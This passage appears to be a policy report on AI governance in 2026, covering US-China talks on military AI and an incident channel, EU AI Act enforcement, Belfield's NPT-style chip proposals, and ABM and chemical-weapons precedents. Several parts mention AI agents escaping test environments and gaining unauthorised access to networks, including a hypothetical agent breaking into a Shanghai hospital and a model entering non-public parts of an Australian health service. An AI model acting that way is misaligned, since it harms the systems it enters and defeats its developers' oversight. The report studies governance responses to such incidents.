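Xi and Trump wanted different things from the talks. According to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*, Xi said at the White House that the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Trump told reporters two days later that he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead. China also regards the United Nations as the main place for making rules, with bilateral talks alongside it, according to Guo in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

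Bessent described the American agenda in a speech reported on 11 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary listed neither subject.

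### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the rule from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
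- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

These are different limits. A general who orders an offensive and sends out drones that choose their own targets would comply with the third version, because a person launched the operation, but would violate the first. A broad reading of the rule resembles the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare that the Department of War refused to accept from Anthropic in February, while a narrow reading would hardly constrain either army.

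China's account contains no military rule. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi may well have agreed to it during the talks, but the public evidence that China accepted this limit is an American minister's statement. This makes it a weaker commitment than the one made in Lima, where both leaders affirmed the same sentence.

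The two sides also described regulation differently. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation for safety and wanted to work on sensible rules together, as Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters. But he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The two remarks are compatible if each country writes its own rules and discusses them with the other, which is roughly what the dialogue provides for.

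It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, or what it achieved if it did. The Korea Times said in September that the promised exchange might simply be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. United Daily News later reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

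### Why neither government will slow down

The Lima and Shenzhen understandings address only one of the six decisions about a frontier system, the use of a model. They do not cover training. Advice about testing might influence when a developer releases a model, but it would not bind anyone.

Trump has ruled out a slowdown. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him after the September summit as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, by at least a year in his estimate. Bessent had given a different reason on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. The two explanations are consistent only if China wants the United States alone to slow down, which neither man has shown. If China wants both countries to slow down, it might agree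 to do so, and Bessent's obstacle would disappear.

Chinese officials have a similar suspicion about American motives. On 14 September Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry to respond to the proposals for a slowdown and to Amodei's warning that American security would suffer if China took the lead. The spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular way of pacing AI development.

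Amodei's framing gave the ministry good reason to be suspicious. His September essay combined pacing with measures to preserve the American lead: blocking chip sales to China, preventing the theft of weights and restricting unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. A comfortable lead might make American companies more willing to slow down. But combining pacing with these measures also makes it look like another way to hold China back, which is how Chinese officials already see export controls.

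In late August, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for AI talks. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States should prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. It would do this by investigating those companies, disclosing the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and requiring outside audits.

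The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) considers the second condition mostly met. It cites state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require audits from 2028. That seems generous, because the audits are still more than a year away and the centre could not say whether the federal government was investigating OpenAI. The first condition is probably harder to meet, because many capabilities are both dangerous and commercially valuable. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defend or attack a bank, and can earn its developer a great deal of money.

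### Limits that each state imposes on the other

In practice, the United States limits Chinese AI development by restricting the supply of chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is the second-tier H200. Remler says that leaders of China's top AI laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up.

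China's own decisions caused part of that shortage. Lee explains that officials in Beijing delayed purchases of the H200 because they disagreed about whether it would deepen China's dependence on American technology. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Three days later Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few of the chips.

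A ban on selling chips does not stop a Chinese developer from renting them in another country's data centre and sending its training job over the internet. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting such remote access. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them. The next day, Guo accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the use of American law to control dealings outside America.

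China has not accepted any of these limits on its compute. It stays within them only where it has no alternative, and it is trying to build one. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is wrong, the limits will weaken without any negotiation.

On 16 October China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would control, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's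 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

Under the Chinese draft, a foreign hospital could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need a licence to install it on the hospital's computers. The US government's June order against Anthropic also covered online access. The Chinese draft also does much less to limit the other country's developers, because American companies do not depend on Chinese models to train their own.

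Trade policy has produced something closer to mutual limits. According to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, the two countries' leaders pledged in Busan in October 2025 to avoid steps that the other side would see as major escalations. The main such steps were American controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

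Each side can easily see whether the other has kept this bargain, and each can retaliate if it has not. But they disagree about what counts as an escalation. Guo said in November that the American chip measures ran counter to the countries' common understandings and that China would do "what is necessary" to protect its interests. Evidently neither the Trump administration nor Xi thought the new rules were a reason to cancel the meeting in Shenzhen.

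### What an incident channel would need

The warning channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, but as of 17 November the governments had not publicly said who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. These details would matter if, for example, an AI agent built on Alder escaped from a test and broke into a Shanghai hospital's network. The hospital's engineers would see an attack coming from American servers, and a quick warning from Washington could stop Chinese officials from mistaking the accident for a deliberate strike.

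Washington first has to know about the accident. Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Anthropic promised the US government in June to report significant jailbreaks and misuse, but its promise does not cover Alder's developer. Before the September talks, the United States reportedly suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. That would let the company that caused the accident decide whether to report it, and the company may fear lawsuits or losing customers.

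China's binding AI rules have a different weakness because, as Zhao explains, they apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public. They might not cover a research model that escaped before release, like most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Chinese technical guidance mentions models that break out of test environments, but it is not binding.

The governments also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests notifying the other side when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Alder's agent would meet Triolo's threshold as soon as it entered the network, but Chan's only when it disrupted the hospital.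 Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings, probably including many trivial ones, while Chan's would produce fewer notifications but some would arrive after the damage.

Neither definition clearly covers an accident in a third country. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. China would have had an interest in knowing that the model could do this.

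A warning has to be detailed enough to be useful without giving away secrets. If Washington explained how Alder's agent got in, it might reveal a software flaw that also exists in American hospitals. If China confirmed the break-in, the Americans would learn which Chinese defences had failed. Chan suggests starting with technical information that does not expose sensitive details. A first message could give the time, the network addresses the agent was using and the steps under way to shut it down. Chinese engineers could then block the agent without learning how it worked.

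Such detail would also make the message more believable. A government that had attacked deliberately could still call it an accident, so an apology alone would prove little. A list of addresses would be better evidence of good faith if the attack stopped when the hospital blocked them.

Finally, an AI crisis channel needs people to answer it. Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Experience with military hotlines is discouraging. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, China suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but have used it little since. Defence officials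 met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication. A separate AI channel run by technical staff might survive a dispute over Taiwan more easily than a military hotline, though either government could still cut it off.

### Is this the most the relationship can bear?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on. The United States leads in AI and fears losing its advantage, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up and does not want to accept second place. McGuire would like them to go further, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as favouring some constraints on China's development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

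MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake even to seek such constraints now. They want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with each side acting for its own reasons, as in Lima. Red lines might come later, once the experts had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks. The governments have not really kept trade and AI safety separate. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September session took place under the trade consultation mechanism, so the officials responsible for AI safety are also bargaining over tariffs. That gives the talks political weight, but also means a dispute over chips could more easily disrupt them.

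The Center for American Progress is more ambitious and argues that the two governments need a shared interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and a rogue American model that caused chaos in China could threaten it. Before the September talks, the centre proposed five results:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a genuine security threat.
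3. A regular working group on pacing.
4. A joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control.
5. A statement by both presidents on the danger of losing control.

The September summit clearly produced only the first of these, and only as a plan. It also set a date for further talks, but gave them no mandate to discuss pacing.

The record so far supports McGuire's caution. Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal", but nothing followed for well over a year. The governments returned to the subject because Mythos alarmed them, and Lima seems to have had little to do with it. McGuire's ceiling is not necessarily permanent, because another alarming model or accident could raise it again. An existing channel would then be valuable, since officials would already know whom to call and might share a vocabulary.

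Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The most plausible place to start is the threshold for notifying each other of accidents. To set it, American and Chinese experts would have to agree on what makes an AI system dangerous to both countries. That agreement would provide much of the definition of a genuine security threat that CCTV demanded, and any later limit on development would need the same definition.

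## Countries without frontier developers: market rules, access and joint projects

Most governments have no frontier developer, and their citizens use models that belong to foreign companies, which obey a foreign government. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic complied with a US export order by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, because it could not tell foreign customers from American ones.

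The government of a country without frontier developers can set conditions for entry to its market, offer restraint in return for a guaranteed supply, or help build the models. It can also run open-weight models instead of relying on a supplier.

### Reactions to the June cutoff

The immediate economic damage was small. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+, pointed out that the models had only just come out, so probably no European company had built its business around them.

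Politicians took it more seriously. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported their comments, which the site Mitk carries in Armenian translation. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation relying on others for its technology could be cut off overnight. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying out the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted his access to Fable 5 restored. Several concluded that their countries should develop more AI of their own.

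The European Commission, the EU's executive, drew a similar conclusion. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the cutoff showed why Europe needed stronger technological sovereignty and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Europeans would still have lost the models if the order had met that second demand by withdrawing them from Americans too.

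Researchers disagree about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models to compete with Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments, backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gives some support to Röttger's pessimism, saying that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacks the large data centres and the electricity to run them.

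Contracts would protect allied countries' access to a model only if the US government signed them. A hospital with a perfect contract for Fable 5 would still have lost the model in June, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department whatever it had promised its customers. A US promise to exempt allied countries looks feasible, since the department exempted some trusted partners and their foreign employees two weeks later.

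### What the EU AI Act requires of foreign developers

The EU can set conditions for selling an American company's AI model in Europe, but it cannot order the company to keep the model running. The EU's AI Act sets such conditions for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, they apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their unusual capabilities could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security or basic rights. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model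 to test it, partly by attacking it, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against cyberattacks.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

The rules have much less effect on the decision to train. They govern how a developer tests and guards a model, but not whether it may build one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says they cover a model's whole life cycle, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported in October. But a developer has no duties under them for a model it never offers in Europe. This could be a serious gap, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

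### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts drew up a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code was published in July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove some other way that it obeys the law. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

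The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, as TechInformed reported, criticised the rest of the code as "overreach". Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are also not on the list.

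A company's signature is fairly good evidence that it has accepted a limit in H. L. A. Hart's sense. Hart allowed for self-interested motives, so this holds even if the company signed to avoid trouble with the regulator. The US government has not accepted the limit on its companies' behalf, and Bertuzzi reported that it accused the Commission of forcing them to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

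The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require changes. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

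The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48 says that Chinese companies also received requests.

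On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

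That is a weakness in a system that relies on developers to report on themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers say about their computing power and test results.

The Act may also require less than Virkkunen suggests. She told reporters that it obliges the developer of a very capable model to have outside experts test it, but CSIS says that the text does not require third-party evaluations. The code of practice does call for them, with exceptions, so the Commission probably has a stronger case for requiring them from OpenAI, which signed the code, than from Meta, which did not.

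The European Commission's *Article 93* allows officials to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall its model if the developer fails to satisfy them. For users, this would have the same result as the American order in June. A European government that wants both safe models and a reliable supply will therefore hesitate to use its strongest power, and developers know that. A small country outside the EU has even less leverage, because a developer would lose little by leaving its market.

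Article 93 also offers a gentler procedure, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk proposes measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This comes close to mutual recognition between the developer and the Commission, because the developer accepts a limit it helped to write and the Commission publicly closes the case. The procedure does not limit the US government, which could still withdraw the model.

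The EU would need an agreement with other governments to do that. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections and is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter asks EU leaders to support it.

### The nuclear bargain and how AI differs

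The best-known exchange of restraint for access is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them and accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, including inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Under Article III, parties may supply nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

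Each side accepts a limit under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the limits are unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons made a definite commitment not to acquire them, while Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament.

Under an equivalent arrangement for AI, a country would promise not to train frontier systems, or to train them only under agreed safeguards. Governments with frontier developers would guarantee that country access to the developers' models and would accept limits of their own.

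Most countries without frontier developers would have little to bargain with. In the 1960s, countries such as Sweden and West Germany had the science and industry to build a nuclear bomb, so their promise not to build one was valuable. Hardly any country today could train a rival to Fable 5, so a promise not to try is worth little. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are in a stronger position because the world's advanced chips depend on their companies, but they would be bargaining with supplies rather than a promise of restraint.

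Safe access is also harder to separate from dangerous access with AI than with nuclear power. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium not enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors can measure the enrichment. With AI, a hospital's engineers and a criminal gang may want the same ability to find software flaws.

Cutting off supply also takes effect much faster with AI than with nuclear fuel. A nuclear power station usually has fuel in its reactor for a year or more, so its owner has time to negotiate or find another supplier. A customer using an online model loses access within minutes of a cutoff. A guarantee of access would therefore need a long notice period or a copy of the weights in the customer's own country. The supplier would resist handing over a copy because anyone who stole the weights could copy them without limit, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel.

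### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge tried to solve some of these problems in September 2024. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions that would reinforce one another. Access to advanced chips is the main reward for joining each of them.

| Institution | What it would do | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
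| National regulation | Make developers report large training runs, protect the weights and submit to tests; later, perhaps, approve each run | Each state |
| International AI Agency | Set common safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI | Member states, probably US allies without China |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let states import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if they meet the agency's standards | The participating states, above all the chip producers |
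| Allied public-private partnership | Pool money and chips to train frontier systems | Mainly the US government |

The Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on Article III of the NPT. It would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield argues that a country could not evade it by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. A state that failed to meet the standards could buy again once it complied. This would improve on the American order of June 2026, because a government would know in advance how to keep its supply.

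The limit is also fairly equal on paper, since it would bar every member from using its chips for excessively risky training runs. But the United States could enforce it against the United Arab Emirates, for example, far more easily than anyone could enforce it against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield acknowledges the complaint that such an agreement, like the NPT, would unfairly divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

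The partnership would go further by making allies co-owners. Belfield compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Several allies shared that programme's costs with the United States, and an American company, Lockheed Martin, led the work. Private developers could eventually join the partnership, and the most advanced chips might go only to it. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

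Allies would get little formal power in return for their money. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority vote and by votes weighted by contribution, but thinks all three risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. He expects the US government to be the main decision-maker and to notify or consult its allies, who could object or, as a last resort, leave.

An ally's right to leave a joint project is worth most before it has invested, because leaving later would mean losing its access and perhaps its investment. In Belfield's account of the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the atomic bomb after the war. He thinks allies could strengthen their position by threatening to start a rival project that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers.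 But he doubts that the East Asian members would risk losing American military protection.

The computers would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield gives two options for the finished model:

- **Central access.** The partnership keeps the weights, and users in member countries reach the model online.
- **Licensed copies.** The partnership sends the weights to approved companies or public agencies in each country, and inspectors check that nobody copies them or trains the model for dangerous purposes.

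Central access would leave allies as exposed to an American cut-off order as they were in June 2026. Licensed copies would protect them better, but another part of Belfield's plan could remove that protection. He suggests that advanced chips might need a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slow down or stop without it. If the United States issued the certificates, it could shut down a model running in Paris without touching the weights.

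Belfield also describes a technique that could prevent chips from starting a frontier training run until every designated party had approved it electronically. He presents this mainly as a way to make diverted chips useless, but he notes that it would give each party a veto. If several allied governments were among those parties, the United States could not start a run on those chips without their approval. That would be a much stronger right than consultation, so it would be much harder to get Washington to accept.

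### Open-weight models as a way out

A country can avoid most of this bargaining by downloading a model, because the developer cannot then switch it off, even if ordered to. The country would need enough computing power to run the model, but this is far less than it takes to train one.

Countries that rely on open-weight models give up some capability, because the best of these models still trail the best closed ones. A delay of a few months would hardly matter to a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes, but it would matter more to the team defending the hospital's network, because attackers might have a newer model.

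A country that uses open weights also depends on someone else for the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June cutoff that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights, and that Europe needs several providers of its own. A country that relied on a Chinese open-weight model would be replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one, though it could keep the versions it already had.

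Good open-weight models would also weaken Belfield's plan, whose main sanction is withholding chips. A country refused the chips for a frontier training run could not build its own frontier systems, but it could still download and use those that others had published.

Once a model is published, it is almost impossible to limit who controls it. Arab48 reports that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's extra duties. The Commission could therefore fine the developer and have the model removed from the developer's website, but it could not recall downloaded copies or make the people who have them keep the model's safeguards. Anthropic runs the classifiers that protect Fable 5 on its own service, whereas someone running an open model can leave such filters out.

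Limits on closed models alone may therefore only delay wider access to their abilities. If open-weight models matched a new closed model's hacking abilities after six months, defenders would have roughly that long to repair their systems before those abilities became available to everyone. To do more than delay access, governments, including China's, would have to reach an agreement before the weights are published.

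Licensed copies look like the best compromise for a country that wants both a secure supply and enforceable limits. Foreign hospitals could keep using Alder, the imaginary American model, after a political quarrel, and a known operator would remain responsible for its safeguards. The US government would have to give up the power to switch the model off overnight, including through the chips it runs on, and the host country would have to let inspectors into its data centre.

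## Arms control precedents: the ABM Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention put the same basic limits on every party, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits some countries much more than others. The 1972 ABM Treaty stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit privately owned factories.

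### Why both sides gave up missile defences

An anti-ballistic missile system uses radars to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. That sounds purely defensive, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case for limiting such systems. He thought it made more sense to limit the weapons that kill people.

The American argument for limiting missile defences was that they would be most useful to a country that struck first. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 700 of the victim's. The 300 survivors could still ruin the attacker, so neither country attacks. But a nationwide defence that could never stop 1,000 missiles might stop most of 300. If one country built such a defence, the other would respond by building more missiles. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile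 Systems* (1972) gives this as a reason for the limits, stating that they would help curb the race in offensive weapons.

Under the ABM Treaty, each government wanted the other's missile defences limited so that its own missiles would remain a credible threat. It gave up fairly little by limiting its own defences, since the rival could have overwhelmed any defence by adding missiles. The United States closed its only missile defence site in 1976, after a few months of full operation.

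The Soviet government took five years to go from rejecting limits on missile defences to signing the ABM Treaty. At talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI. They might also change their minds, but the Soviet government did so only once it saw a benefit to itself.

### What the treaty limited and how each side checked

The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974) cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow, and the United States kept the one around its missile field.

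The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and it barred both sides from transferring missile defences to other countries. It restricted radars because large ones take years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptors comparatively quickly. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards.

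Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side used its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check the other's compliance, and there were no inspectors. Both governments accepted a limit on secrecy as well as on weapons, since each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. The Soviet Union could keep building missiles under a factory roof, as it always had, but it could not put a new camouflage net over a launcher to hide it from American cameras.

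Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two sides discussed doubts about compliance. It could not rule against either side, but it was useful where the text was vague. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) reports that the two countries settled several unclear points with agreed statements, such as one on what counted as testing a missile "in ABM mode".

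### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation of the ABM Treaty over a huge radar it was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space. This was a shrewd answer because the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose, as a US State Department analysis explains. Satellites could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what it was for. The Soviet paper *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* also made a counter-accusation about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

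In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev privately acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty's rule on location and direction.

A review meeting in Geneva broke up in August 1988 when the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States called new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until they did. The United States also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty.

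The American threat had force because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted an agreement to reduce strategic weapons. He first offered to turn the station into a space research centre, then in September 1989 promised President George H. W. Bush that he would remove it without conditions. That month Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Americans that it was an early-warning radar, built inland for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition began in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

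The Soviet Union took about seven years to remedy the breach, and it did so to get something it wanted outside the treaty. The United States could wait because the unfinished radar protected nothing. Shevardnadze's speech also fits H. L. A. Hart's account of accepting a rule, since he conceded the breach and criticised his own government for it.

### The American withdrawal

Either country could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the US government was more worried about a country such as North Korea launching a few missiles, which a modest defence might stop.

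Russia called the decision a mistake but had no legal means to prevent it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. The ABM Treaty had lasted 30 years and ended under its own rules, when one party no longer thought that limiting the other's defences was worth accepting limits on its own.

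### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches companies

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that governments owned, but private companies make most of the world's toxic chemicals. Companies cannot sign treaties, so the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to them through its 193 member states. Each state must make the banned activities a crime for every person and company on its territory. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention.

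In Britain, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero serves as the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. A British factory owner's duties come from the Act, not the convention, and inspectors can enter the factory because Britain has promised them access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity fit that use. Separate lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals need checking. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, while the rules for ordinary industry are lighter.

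| What a plant makes | Declares above (a year) | Routine inspection above (a year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 ingredients, such as one used in flame retardants | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

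The company reports its figures to the national authority, which sends declarations to the OPCW every year. Inspectors check that a plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can examine equipment and take samples, and at Schedule 2 plants they can also see the relevant records. They choose plants so that owners cannot predict the visits.

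### Managed access and challenge inspections

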